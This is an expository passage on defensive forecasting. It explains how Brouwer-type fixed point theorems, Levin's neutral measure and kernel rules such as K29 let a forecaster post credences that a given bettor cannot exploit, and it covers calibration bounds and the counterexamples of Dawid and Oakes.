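This uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem. A set is *convex* if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and *compact* if it is bounded and includes its edges. The theorem states that every continuous function from a nonempty compact convex set (in finitely many dimensions) to itself has a fixed point. For example, if someone spreads a map of a rectangular park on the ground inside the park, some point on the map lies exactly above the place it represents.

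In one dimension this is the intermediate value theorem again. If g is continuous and maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself, then g(x) − x cannot be negative at 0 or positive at 1, so it must be zero somewhere.

Without the conditions on the set, a function may have no fixed point. A circle, for example, is not convex, and a quarter turn moves every point on it. If the interval from 0 to 1 lacks its endpoint 1, the function that moves every point halfway toward 1 has no fixed point. Similarly, a forecaster who refuses on principle to post a credence of exactly 1 has no safe credence to post against someone who buys four shares whatever the price.

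In their Fixed Point Lemma, Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's theorem to prove that for any continuous policy there are credences at which the bettor makes no profit in any world.

They first give credence 0 to every claim that the bettor does not trade this round. This is safe however likely those claims are, since nobody is betting on them. Each price is between 0 and 1, so the possible price lists for the remaining n claims form an n-dimensional cube, which is compact and convex.

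They then define a function that adjusts the prices. It adds the number of shares the bettor would buy to the price of each claim (or subtracts the number the bettor would sell), and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{fix}(p)_i = \max\bigl(0,\ \min(1,\ p_i + Q_i(p))\bigr).$$

Suppose two claims are priced at 0.9 and 0.2, and at those prices the bettor buys 0.3 shares of the first and sells 0.5 of the second. Adding each trade to its price gives 1.2 and −0.3, which are capped to stay between 0 and 1, so the adjusted prices are 1 and 0. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that it is odd to add a number of shares to a price. The mismatch in units does not affect the proof, which uses only the direction of each trade. Multiplying all the trades by the same positive number would not change the fixed points.

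The adjustment is continuous because the policy is, and clipping keeps its output in the cube. By Brouwer's theorem, it leaves some list of prices p unchanged.

Suppose the bettor buys claim i at these prices. Then p<sub>i</sub> + Q<sub>i</sub>(p) is greater than p<sub>i</sub>, so the adjusted price can equal p<sub>i</sub> only if clipping cancels the whole increase. That requires p<sub>i</sub> to be 1, so the bettor pays a dollar a share. By the same reasoning, any claim the bettor sells must have a price of 0, so the bettor receives nothing for it.

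| Trade in claim i at the fixed point | Price | Profit if true | Profit if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy q shares | 1 | 0 | −q |
| None | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell q shares | 0 | −q | 0 |

The bettor cannot gain on any claim, whichever way it turns out. Adding up the claims gives

$$\sum_i Q_i(p)\,(w_i - p_i) \le 0$$

for every assignment of true and false, including the absurd ones. The forecaster does not need to know which worlds are consistent, because no term in the sum is ever positive.

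The lemma guarantees that safe credences exist but gives no method for finding them. Repeating the adjustment may not work. For example, the capped policy from before has only one safe credence, 0.8. If the forecaster starts at 0.5, the bettor buys one share, and the adjustment moves the price to 1. The bettor then sells one share, which moves the price to 0. At 0 the bettor buys one share again, so the price alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Garrabrant and colleagues instead search through lists of rational credences for one that is close enough to a fixed point, which allows the bettor a small profit.

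### A policy on a claim and its negation

Suppose a bettor watches the prices of a claim A and its negation. Call these prices a and b. The bettor trades 1 − a − b shares of each, buying both when they cost less than a dollar together and selling both when they cost more. In a consistent world exactly one of the two shares pays a dollar, so the profit is

$$(1-a-b)\times(1-a-b) = (1-a-b)^2.$$

This is the trade toward the nearest coherent credences from de Finetti's proof, at twice the size.

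| a | b | Trade in each claim | Profit if exactly one is true (dollars) | Profit if both are true (dollars) | Profit if neither is true (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | buy 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | buy 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.56 | −0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | sell 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | sell 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

At every fixed point, a and b add up to 1. If they added up to less, the bettor would be buying both claims. At a fixed point, the bettor can be buying a claim only if its price is 1, so both prices would be 1 and their sum would be 2, a contradiction. If they added up to more than 1, the bettor would be selling both claims, so both prices would have to be 0 and their sum would be 0, again a contradiction. Conversely, any pair that adds up to 1 is a fixed point because the bettor trades nothing there.

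The forecaster's credences in A and its negation are therefore coherent, even though the laws of probability do not appear in the lemma and she need not know that the two claims are related. The policy reflects the bettor's knowledge that they are related, but no view about how likely A is, so credences of 0.01 and 0.99 are as safe as 0.5 and 0.5.

### Restricting the search to coherent credences

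If the bettor's policy does not penalize incoherence, the Fixed Point Lemma may produce incoherent credences. For example, against the bettor who trades 10 × (0.3 − p) shares of both rain and no rain, it produces a credence of 0.3 in each. A forecaster who also wants coherence can look for a fixed point in a smaller set that contains only coherent credences.

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, prove a version of the result for any nonempty compact convex set C. For every continuous function Q on C, there is a point y in C such that

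$$Q(y)\cdot(x-y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } C.$$

If C is the cube of all price lists, this is the Fixed Point Lemma. If C is the convex hull of the consistent worlds, then y is a coherent list of credences, and the formula implies that the bettor does not profit in any consistent world.

The proof uses a map that takes p to p + Q(p), and then to the nearest point of C. The second step generalizes clipping, since moving to the nearest point of a cube is the same as clipping each price. Brouwer's theorem again gives a point y that the map leaves unchanged. Q(y) must be zero if y is in the interior of C, but if y is on the boundary, the trades may push outward at right angles to it, because the move back to C then cancels them. Foster and Hart call the theorem "Outgoing Fixed Point" for this reason, and trace it to a 1966 lemma by Philip Hartman and Guido Stampacchia.

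The coherent credences for rain and no rain form the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Against the bettor who trades 10 × (0.3 − p) shares of each, the safe point on this segment is (0.5, 0.5). The bettor still sells 2 shares of each claim there and collects 2 dollars. Exactly one claim is true, so the bettor then pays out 2 dollars and makes nothing.

| Credences | Bettor's trade | Profit in a consistent world (dollars) | Profit if neither claim is true (dollars) |
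|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | sell 2 of each | 0 | 2.00 |

The advantage of the coherent pair is that no other bettor can make a Dutch book against it. The pair is unsafe only in a world where it neither rains nor fails to rain. The forecaster can safely ignore that world, but with mathematical claims she may not know which worlds to ignore. Using the cube doesn't require knowing this, so it suits a reasoner who is still working out the logic.

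Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues use the smaller set. They represent the possible outcomes of a round as points and require the forecast to lie in the convex hull of those points. They justify this with the Dutch book argument that any forecast outside the hull allows the bettor a sure win. They also allow infinitely many dimensions, for which they replace Brouwer's theorem with a generalization, the Schauder–Tikhonov theorem.

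No proof of the general result can avoid something as strong as Brouwer's theorem, because, as Foster and Hart note, the two are equivalent. To see this, let g be any continuous function from C to itself, and imagine a bettor who trades g(p) − p. There is a point y at which this bettor profits at no point of C. One of those points is g(y), so

$$(g(y)-y)\cdot(g(y)-y) \le 0.$$

The left side is the squared distance between g(y) and y. It must be zero, so y is a fixed point of g. A method for finding safe credences against every continuous policy would therefore also find fixed points of every continuous function.

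### Levin's neutral measure

The idea is older than defensive forecasting. *Predictions as statements and decisions*, Vovk's review of the field, traces it to the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin, who was working on a question Andrei Kolmogorov and his school had raised about which observations should lead someone to reject a probabilistic theory.

Suppose a theory gives a probability measure P over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. In Levin's framework, a *test of randomness* gives each sequence ω a score t(ω, P), and the average score under P can be at most 1. If P is correct, the probability of a score of 100 or more is at most 1 in 100, so a high score is a reason to reject P. The test must also be lower semicontinuous, a weak form of continuity meaning that a score above some level stays above it for all sequences and measures close enough to the original ones.

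A test can be read as a bet whose terms the bettor has announced in advance. The bettor pays a dollar for a ticket that returns t(ω, P) dollars, which according to P is worth no more than a dollar on average. Levin proved that for any test there is a measure P with

$$t(\omega, P) \le 1 \quad \text{for every } \omega.$$

Against this measure, the ticket never returns more than it cost, whatever sequence occurs.

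Vovk's proof uses Ky Fan's minimax theorem, a result from game theory. Let φ(Q, P) be the average score of a test of P when the sequences come from Q. The definition of a test ensures that φ(P, P) is at most 1 for every P. The theorem then gives a single measure P\* for which φ(Q, P\*) is at most 1 for every Q. If Q is certain to produce one particular sequence, then φ(Q, P\*) is that sequence's score, so every score against P\* is at most 1.

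A universal test also exists that is, up to a constant factor, at least as demanding as every other test that a computer can approximate from below. A measure that passes this test with every sequence is called *neutral*. Peter Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) points out that no experimental outcome could refute the theory that a neutral measure underlies the experiment. Canel (2026), in *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond*, describes the history as an arms race between tests and measures. A measure must spread its probability more widely to pass more powerful tests, but a more complicated measure also gives the tests more information to work with. Levin's theorem resolved the question by proving that a neutral measure exists.

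Canel dates the result to 1973 and Vovk dates it to 1976. Levin's proof left out most of the details. Gács later wrote out a full proof using Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial result that can also be used to prove Brouwer's theorem. Adam Day and Joseph Miller gave another using Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to functions whose values are sets. Canel follows Day and Miller, and also applies the argument outside the theory of randomness to prove that Gibbs measures exist. A Gibbs measure describes the state of a physical system, such as a magnet, at a given temperature. Canel constructs a test that only a Gibbs measure can pass, and the result guarantees that some measure passes every test.

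A neutral measure is strange because it is irrefutable. Canel shows that such a measure must give a positive probability to every sequence that a computer program can generate, such as all 0s or the binary digits of π. Otherwise the universal test could reject the measure when that sequence occurred.

It also follows that no program can compute a neutral measure. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011) gives a short argument. If a program could compute the measure, another program could use it to build a sequence one digit at a time, always choosing a digit whose probability, given the digits so far, is at most 2/3. The first n digits would have probability at most (2/3)<sup>n</sup>, so the whole sequence would have probability zero. But a neutral measure would have to give the sequence positive probability, because a program generated it.

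Compactness matters here as it does for prices. Gács proves in his notes that no neutral measure exists on the natural numbers. Any measure assigns very little probability to the numbers beyond some point, and a test can give all of those numbers high scores. Adding a point at infinity makes the set compact, and then a neutral measure exists. The missing point plays the same role as the missing credence of 1 when a forecaster faces a bettor who always buys.

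Akimichi Takemura, one of the inventors of defensive forecasting, turned Levin's result into a game with separate rounds in 2004. Levin's version needs a measure on whole infinite sequences, and if the forecaster receives data before each forecast, the measure must also assign probabilities to the data. In Takemura's game, the forecaster needs only one forecast at a time and can take the data as given. She also defends against one chosen test instead of the universal test. Vovk points out that this removes the problem with computation for a wide class of forecasting games, since a computer can produce forecasts that pass any test a computer can carry out.

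### Market-clearing prices

Economists use a close relative of this proof to show that markets can have equilibrium prices. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu published such a proof in 1954, and Lionel McKenzie published another independently in the same year. In a common textbook version, only relative prices matter, so the prices of all goods are scaled to add up to 1. For each good i, let z<sub>i</sub>(p) be the excess demand, meaning the amount people want to buy at prices p minus the amount available. An adjustment raises the price of every good in excess demand, and then scales the prices to add up to 1 again:

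$$g(p)_i = \frac{p_i + \max(0, z_i(p))}{1 + \sum_j \max(0, z_j(p))}.$$

If demand varies continuously with prices, Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point. There, each price satisfies

$$p_i \sum_j \max(0, z_j) = \max(0, z_i).$$

We multiply both sides by z<sub>i</sub> and add up over all goods. People can spend only what they earn from selling, so the total value of excess demand, Σp<sub>i</sub>z<sub>i</sub>, is zero (Walras's law), which makes the left side zero. The right side is a sum of squares, so every term in it must be zero, which means that no good is in excess demand.

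The forecaster is like the auctioneer in Léon Walras's account of markets, who calls out prices and adjusts them until supply equals demand. The bettor's policy corresponds to excess demand.

| | Market for goods | Prices for claims |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Raise the price of goods in excess demand, then rescale | Add the shares bought or subtract the shares sold, then clip |
| Buyers still unsatisfied at the fixed point | None | Possible only at a price of 1 |
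| Supply left over at the fixed point | Possible only at a price of 0 | Possible only at a price of 0 |
| Assumption about budgets | Everyone's purchases must match their income | None |

In economics, free goods such as air have leftover supply at a price of zero. The exception for leftover demand at a price of 1 is specific to betting. A share never pays more than a dollar, so the forecaster can meet that demand without risk. This is also why the proof for credences does not need Walras's law.

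In 1960 Herbert Scarf described simple economies in which prices that rise with excess demand and fall with excess supply never settle, even though an equilibrium exists. The same happens to the rain and wind prices when the forecaster corrects them one at a time.

Stock exchanges do something similar when they open for the day. They collect orders that state how much each trader would buy or sell at various prices, and then choose one price for everyone. A forecaster can do the same with a group of bettors by adding up their policies. Suppose that at price p, one bettor trades 0.9 − p shares of a claim and another trades 0.3 − p. Together they trade 1.2 − 2p, which is zero at a price of 0.6. At that price the first bettor buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3, so the forecaster has no net position.

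The forecaster is then safe from the group, but individual members can still win or lose money. If the claim is true, the first bettor gains 12 cents and the second loses 12 cents. If this happens in every round, the forecaster breaks even, while the first bettor's profits grow without limit as long as the second can keep paying.

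## Forecasting rules made from a single betting test

A forecaster who can keep any one known bettor from profiting can choose which bettor to defend against. Defensive forecasting uses this choice to give her forecasts a property she wants, such as being right on average. She imagines a bettor who would grow rich if her forecasts lacked the property, and in every round she posts a credence at which this bettor makes no profit. Her forecasts then have the property whatever the outcomes.

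### How a bettor tests a law of probability

Jean Ville proved in 1939 that betting can serve as a statistical test. Shafer (2007) explains the theorem in *Game-Theoretic Probability and Defensive Forecasting*. Suppose a bettor starts with 1 dollar, trades at the prices of a probability model and never risks going into debt. If the model is correct, the probability that the bettor ever reaches 100 dollars is at most 1 in 100. Conversely, for every event with a probability below 1 in 100 under the model, the bettor has a strategy that turns the dollar into at least 100 dollars if the event happens. Reaching 100 dollars is therefore as good a reason to doubt the model as seeing an event with a probability of 1 in 100 under the model.

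Laws of probability can be restated as betting strategies in this way. Let w<sub>t</sub> be the outcome of round t (1 or 0) and p<sub>t</sub> the forecast. The strong law of large numbers states that the average of the errors w<sub>t</sub> − p<sub>t</sub> tends to zero with probability 1. To test it, a bettor can spend each round buying a number of shares equal to a small fraction ε of the money they have. After n rounds, 1 dollar has become

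$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} \bigl(1 + \varepsilon\,(w_t - p_t)\bigr).$$

If the forecaster always posts 0.5 and ε is 0.1, the bettor gains 5 percent when the event happens and loses 5 percent when it does not. If it happens in 700 of 1,000 rounds, the bettor ends with more than 140 million dollars.

Vovk and colleagues turn this around. Suppose the bettor's money never exceeds C dollars. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 + x) is at least x − x² when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, gives

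$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(w_t - p_t) \ \le\ \frac{\ln C}{\varepsilon n} + \varepsilon.$$

A forecaster who never lets the bettor gain keeps C at 1, so her average error is at most ε.

This bettor buys at every price, so the forecaster defends herself by posting 1 every time, which keeps her from forecasting too low. A second bettor, who sells, tests for forecasts that are too high. When ε is very small, the two together buy if the forecaster's total error so far is positive and sell if it is negative. The forecaster posts 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and her total error never exceeds 1 in either direction. Vovk and colleagues comment that she controls the error too well for the forecasts to be interesting.

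### Repeating the last outcome

Perdomo and Recht derive the same rule without mentioning bets. Let E<sub>T</sub> be the total error after T rounds. Then

$$E_T^2 = E_{T-1}^2 + 2\,(w_T - p_T)\,E_{T-1} + (w_T - p_T)^2.$$

The forecaster knows E<sub>T−1</sub> when she chooses p<sub>T</sub>. If E<sub>T−1</sub> is positive, she can post 1. Then w<sub>T</sub> − 1 is 0 or −1, so the middle term is not positive. If E<sub>T−1</sub> is negative, posting 0 has the same effect. The last term is at most 1, so the squared total grows by at most 1 each round. After T rounds it is at most T, so the average error is at most 1/√T.

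The rule does better than that. Suppose the forecaster posts 0 at the start and whenever the total is exactly zero.

| Round | Total error before | Forecast | Outcome | Total error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total error always equals the latest outcome, so each forecast repeats the outcome before it. Every outcome except the last appears once as an outcome and once as a forecast, and these cancel. This leaves an average error of w<sub>T</sub>/T, which is at most 1/T.

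No method can guarantee an average error below 1/(2T) over T rounds, because the two possible outcomes of the last round give total errors that differ by 1, and at least one of those totals must be at least 1/2 from zero. Vovk notes in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* that a forecaster can reach this limit by forecasting 1/2 in the first round and the previous outcome in each later round. Her total error is then either 1/2 or -1/2 after every round.

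If rain and sun alternate, this forecaster is certain of the wrong weather every day after the first, yet her average error is as small as anyone can guarantee. Perdomo and Recht describe a successful forecast that is even less informative. Suppose a forecaster must name a limit each day so that outcomes fall at or below it 90 percent of the time. She can achieve this almost exactly, without looking at any outcomes, by naming the highest possible value on about nine days in ten and the lowest on the others. A defensive forecast is only as informative as the test it is designed to pass, so a useful forecast needs a more demanding bettor.

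### A bettor who tests calibration

Forecasts are calibrated if the event happens about 30 percent of the time when the forecast is near 0.3, and likewise for every other value. To test this near one value p\*, Vovk and colleagues use a bump, a continuous function I(p) that equals 1 at p\* and falls to 0 a short distance away. The bettor buys ε × I(p) shares for each dollar they have, so they bet only when the forecast is close to p\*. If the forecaster stops this bettor from gaining, the average error of the forecasts under the bump is at most about ε. If the bettor's money can grow to at most C dollars, the bound also includes the term (ln C)/(εn), where n is the number of forecasts under the bump, so it is informative only if n is large enough.

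One bettor can combine many tests by dividing their money among bumps that cover the range from 0 to 1, with a buyer and a seller for each. If any test detects an error, the money assigned to it grows enough to make the bettor rich overall. Shafer calls this combination "quasi-universal" because it covers the failures that matter in practice but misses subtler ones. The combined policy is continuous, so the one-round theorem provides a safe credence in each round.

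Dawid's adversary, who makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, seems to rule this out. Vovk and colleagues show that if the bumps include arbitrarily narrow ones around every value, the forecasts approach 0.5. Forecasts just below 0.5 are always too low and the others always too high, but a continuous bump near 0.5 gives both kinds almost the same weight, so their errors cancel. Only an observer who could measure the forecasts with perfect precision would notice the pattern.

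### The K29 rule

The combined policy becomes much simpler as ε shrinks. For bump number j, the buyer and the seller together trade

$$\varepsilon I_j(p)\left[\prod_{i}\bigl(1+\varepsilon I_j(p_i)(w_i-p_i)\bigr)-\prod_{i}\bigl(1-\varepsilon I_j(p_i)(w_i-p_i)\bigr)\right]$$

shares, where i runs over the past rounds. For very small ε, the first product is roughly 1 plus ε times the sum of the past errors under the bump, and the second is roughly 1 minus the same amount. The 1s cancel, which leaves 2ε² × I<sub>j</sub>(p) times that sum. The factor 2ε² can be dropped because it does not affect where the bettor buys or sells. Adding up the bumps gives

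$$S(p) = \sum_{i} K(p, p_i)\,(w_i - p_i), \qquad K(p,p_i) = \sum_j I_j(p)\,I_j(p_i).$$

The function K is a *kernel*, a measure of how similar two forecasts are. For closely spaced bell-shaped bumps with standard deviation σ, it is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(p-p_i)^2}{4\sigma^2}\right).$$

The K29 rule is to post a credence that this policy cannot exploit. If possible, the forecaster chooses one where S(p) is zero, which means her past errors at similar credences cancel out.

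Suppose she has posted 0.3 ten times and 0.7 ten times, and the event happened five times in each group. The errors add up to +2 at 0.3 and −2 at 0.7. With σ = 0.1, the policy for the next round is as follows:

| Credence | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(p) | 0.74 | 1.96 | 1.35 | 0 | −1.35 | −1.96 | −0.74 |

The bettor buys below 0.5 and sells above it, so the forecaster posts 0.5, which is also how often the event has happened.

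Calibration alone permits poor forecasts. If the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0, posting 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated, as Vovk points out, but posting 1 and 0 in turn would be much better. To fix this, the kernel can compare the data available in each round as well as the forecasts. If the data include whether the round number is odd or even, a bettor can exploit a constant forecast of 0.5 by buying in odd rounds and selling in even ones. Forecasts have good *resolution* if they also match the frequencies among rounds with similar data.

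### The 2005 simulation

Vovk and colleagues tried K29 with σ = 0.01 on artificial data: 1,000 random bits, each with probability 0.5 of being 1, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. They found each forecast by halving the search interval ten times. They compared K29 with Laplace's rule, which forecasts (k + 1)/(n + 1) in round n, where k is the number of ones so far.

The two sets of forecasts were almost indistinguishable on the random bits. K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly after the zeros began. They rose again when the ones began, but lingered around 0.5 on the way. Laplace's rule gives every past outcome equal weight, so its forecasts must be near 0.25 at the end of the zeros and can rise only to about 0.5 by the end of the ones.

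The simulation shows that the method runs with a crude search and can adapt to a change that Laplace's rule largely averages away. It is weak evidence that K29 forecasts well, because it used only one random sequence and the results are plots with no measure of accuracy. The abrupt changes also favor any rule that responds to recent outcomes. A rule that repeated the last outcome would have been wrong at most twice in the final 2,000 rounds, though about 500 times in the first 1,000. On real data, Vovk and colleagues report in one sentence that K29 performed well on a standard benchmark data set, and refer to a 2004 working paper for the details. Perdomo and Recht's tutorial gives proofs but no experiments.

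### The general error bound

The argument about total error extends to many tests at once. Give each forecast p a list of continuous *features* Φ(p), such as the heights of all the bumps at p. The features may also depend on the data for the round. For every feature, the forecaster keeps a running total of her errors, each multiplied by the feature's value at the time. Call the list of totals G. The bettor's policy is to trade S(p) = G · Φ(p) shares, and the forecaster posts a credence that is safe from it. After the next round,

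$$|G_T|^2 = |G_{T-1}|^2 + 2\,(w_T-p_T)\,S(p_T) + (w_T-p_T)^2\,|\Phi(p_T)|^2.$$

The middle term is twice the bettor's profit, so it is never positive. If |Φ| is at most M, the last term is at most M². The squared length of G starts at zero and grows by at most M² a round, so it is at most TM² after T rounds. Dividing G by T gives a list of average errors whose length is at most

$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

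With M = 1, this is 0.01 after 10,000 rounds.

If the features are bumps, S is the K29 policy. K29 is named after Andrei Kolmogorov's 1929 proof of the weak law of large numbers, which expands the same kind of square. The middle term in Kolmogorov's expansion averages zero because the probabilities are true, whereas the forecaster chooses her credences so that the middle term can't be positive. The first derivation of K29 used a shrinking ε and was informal. Vovk and colleagues replaced it with this direct one in their paper on linear protocols, which also covers events with more than two outcomes.

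Vovk later halved the bound. Since w is always 0 or 1,

$$(w-p)^2 = p(1-p) + (1-2p)(w-p).$$

The second term on the right is the profit from trading 1 − 2p shares, so the forecaster can treat it as part of the bettor's policy and defend against it too. This adds ½K(p, p)(1 − 2p) to S(p), which pulls the forecast toward 0.5. The remaining term, p(1 − p), is at most 1/4. The resulting rule, K29\*, has an average error of at most M/(2√T).

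Vovk also proves that an adversary can force the squared length of G to grow by at least p(1 − p)|Φ(p)|² in every round. If the event had probability p, the squared length would grow by exactly this amount on average, so at least one of the two outcomes must produce at least that much growth, and the adversary picks it. This bound does not prove that errors of order √T are unavoidable, because p(1 − p) is zero for a forecaster who always posts 0 or 1.

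These errors can total less than the errors from forecasting the true probabilities. Suppose a fair coin produces the outcomes and someone forecasts 0.5 each time. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the total error will sooner or later exceed any fixed multiple of √T. With a single constant feature, K29\* keeps the total below √T/2 for every T. Vovk finds this puzzling because the true probabilities are surely more useful than K29\*'s forecasts, so they must be better in some other respect, and it is unclear which.

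### Forecasts that could pass for the true probabilities

Small errors on a list of features have a further consequence. Suppose an observer records a score f(p, w) in each round, which depends on the forecast and the outcome. Because w is 0 or 1, the score is

$$f(p,w) = f(p,0) + w\,\bigl[f(p,1)-f(p,0)\bigr].$$

Suppose a coin with probability p of landing heads had decided the outcome. The expected score would be the same expression with p in place of w, so the actual score differs from it by (w − p) times the bracket. If the bracket is a combination of the forecaster's features with weights v, her error bound keeps the average actual score within |v|M/√T of the average expected score.

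Perdomo and Recht, following Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, call this property *outcome indistinguishability*. An observer who looks only at such scores cannot tell the real outcomes from coin flips with the forecast probabilities, even if the real outcomes are not random. An observer who uses a different kind of score, such as one that depends on something missing from the features, may still notice the difference.

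The squared error (w − p)² is a simple case. Its bracket is 1 − 2p, so the forecaster needs only two features, the constant 1 and p itself. If each outcome were 1 with probability p, the expected squared error would be p(1 − p). After 10,000 rounds, the forecaster's average squared error is within about 0.03 of the average of p(1 − p), so she can estimate her accuracy from her forecasts alone.

This makes the forecasts useful for decisions. Suppose someone always takes the action that would have the lowest expected loss if the forecast were the true probability. The argument that this works has three steps:

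1. The person's actual total loss is close to the total expected under the forecasts.
2. That expected total is no higher than it would be for any single action repeated in every round.
3. The expected total for the repeated action is close to what the action would actually have cost.

The person therefore does almost as well as the best fixed action in hindsight. If the outcome of a round never changes an action's loss by more than B, the person's total loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed action by at most 2B√(2T), or about 0.028B a round over 10,000 rounds. The proof requires the effect of the outcome on the person's loss to vary continuously with the forecast, so it does not cover someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 25 percent.

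The same approach lets a forecaster do almost as well as the best of N experts. For each expert, she tracks how far her total squared error exceeds that expert's. She doubles each excess, takes its exponential and adds up the exponentials. The sum starts at N, and Perdomo and Recht show that she can always find a credence at which neither outcome will raise it. Her total squared error therefore exceeds the best expert's by at most ln(N)/2. With 100 experts, the difference is at most about 2.3, however many rounds there are.

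### Smooth calibration and its limits

*Smooth calibration error* combines all the bumps into a single measure. It is the largest value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(p_t)\,(w_t-p_t)$$

for any function f with values between −1 and 1 that never changes faster than its argument. This is a total over all rounds, not an average. Because f cannot change quickly, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5001 have nearly the same weight. An exact measure, which treats each forecast value separately, can jump from zero to a large fraction of T when someone alters a series of identical forecasts by tiny, distinct amounts.

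Perdomo and Recht credit Vovk with the first proof that defensive forecasting keeps this error to order √T. The proof uses the kernel

$$K(p,p') = \tfrac12\min(p,p')^2 + \tfrac12\min(1-p,\,1-p')^2 + \tfrac56,$$

which is never more than 4/3. It comes with a measure of the size of f, the square root of (∫f)² + ∫(f′)². For the functions allowed here, both integrals are at most 1, so the size is at most √2. The error is at most the size of f times the largest value of √K times √T, which is √(8T/3). (Perdomo and Recht print √(2T), but this leaves out the factor of 4/3 from the kernel.) K29\* halves the bound to √(2T/3).

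Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, prove that no forecaster can guarantee an expected smooth calibration error of lower order than √T. In each round of their protocol, the forecaster and an adversary move at the same time. The forecaster may randomize, and the adversary knows all past forecasts. For every forecasting method, some adversary makes the expected error at least 9√T/155, even if the adversary must fix the whole sequence of outcomes in advance. The best previous lower bound was of order T<sup>1/3</sup>. Ji and Gu developed the proof partly with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra.

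Tossing a fair coin is not enough to force errors of this size, because the forecaster can correct the drift in her total error by posting slightly more or less than 0.5, which adds little calibration error. Ji and Gu's adversary makes these corrections add more calibration error by changing the probability of the event to 0.5 + 3E/(4√T), where E is the forecaster's total error so far.

Suppose T is 10,000 and the total is +20, so the event has probability 0.65. To reduce the total by 0.05 on average, the forecaster must post 0.70. If the total is −20, the probability is 0.35, and she must post 0.30. Both forecasts are 0.05 farther from 0.5 than the event's probability. With f(p) = 0.5 − p, each such forecast adds 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 to the calibration error. With a fair coin, the same correction would mean posting 0.55 or 0.45 and would add only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

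If the forecaster instead lets the total reach √T/3 or −√T/3, the adversary repeats one outcome in every remaining round. For example, if the total is positive, the adversary makes the event happen each time, so no later error can be negative and the total never shrinks.

| Smooth calibration error | Bound | With T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Some adversary can force at least | 9√T/155 | 5.8 |
| K29\* guarantees at most | √(2T/3) | 82 |
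| K29 guarantees at most | √(8T/3) | 163 |

The upper bounds hold even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so they also hold when both sides move simultaneously. The lower bound for simultaneous moves also holds when the adversary sees the forecast, because the adversary can ignore it. Order √T is therefore the best possible rate in both games, and the guarantee of K29\* is about 14 times the lower bound.

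## The view that forecasts should be randomised when a policy jumps

The guarantees so far all depend on a continuous policy. Suppose instead that a bettor buys one share at any price below 0.5 and sells one share at 0.5 or above.

| Credence posted | Shares traded | Profit if true (dollars) | Profit if false (dollars) | Maximum profit (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | buy 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
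| 0.49 | buy 1 | 0.51 | −0.49 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | sell 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | sell 1 | −0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

This bettor can make at least 50 cents at every credence, because they trade at every price. Repeated halving doesn't help, because the midpoints (0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on) approach 0.5 from below, and the bettor buys a full share at every one after the first.

### Dawid's and Oakes's counterexamples

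The bettor profits in every round if the outcomes follow Dawid's 1985 rule:

$$w_n = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p_n < 0.5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, points out an oddity in this rule. If a computer program makes the forecasts, the outcomes seem computable too. Some other program could then predict them perfectly, even though the forecasting program is wrong every time.

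Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace the argument back at least to Hilary Putnam in 1963. They also show how fast a bettor can profit from it. A bettor with K dollars buys K/(1 − p) shares if the forecast p is below 0.5, and sells K/p shares otherwise. These bets never risk more than K dollars and double the bettor's money every round, so 1 dollar becomes more than a million dollars after 20 rounds.

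David Oakes used a related argument to answer a question of Dawid's. Dawid had proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster must be certain, by her own probabilities, that her forecasts will turn out calibrated. If they don't, she cannot correct for it without giving up coherence. She could avoid this conflict only if her probabilities were calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes, which Dawid thought doubtful but not impossible. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that it is impossible. He imagined that when the forecast is x, it rains with probability

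$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x + \tfrac12 & \text{if } 0 \le x \le \tfrac12,\\ 1 - x & \text{if } \tfrac12 < x \le 1.\end{cases}$$

It then rains on 80 percent of the days with a forecast of 0.3, and on 20 percent of the days with a forecast of 0.8. Since f(x) never equals x, no forecast she keeps repeating matches the frequency of rain on the days she gives it. The function has to jump somewhere, as Oakes's does at 1/2, because a continuous function from the interval to itself would have a fixed point, and the forecaster could post that and be right.

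### Hiding the draw

Both counterexamples work only if the outcome depends on the exact forecast. A forecaster can prevent this by choosing her forecast at random and keeping it secret until the bettor has declared a policy and the outcome has occurred.

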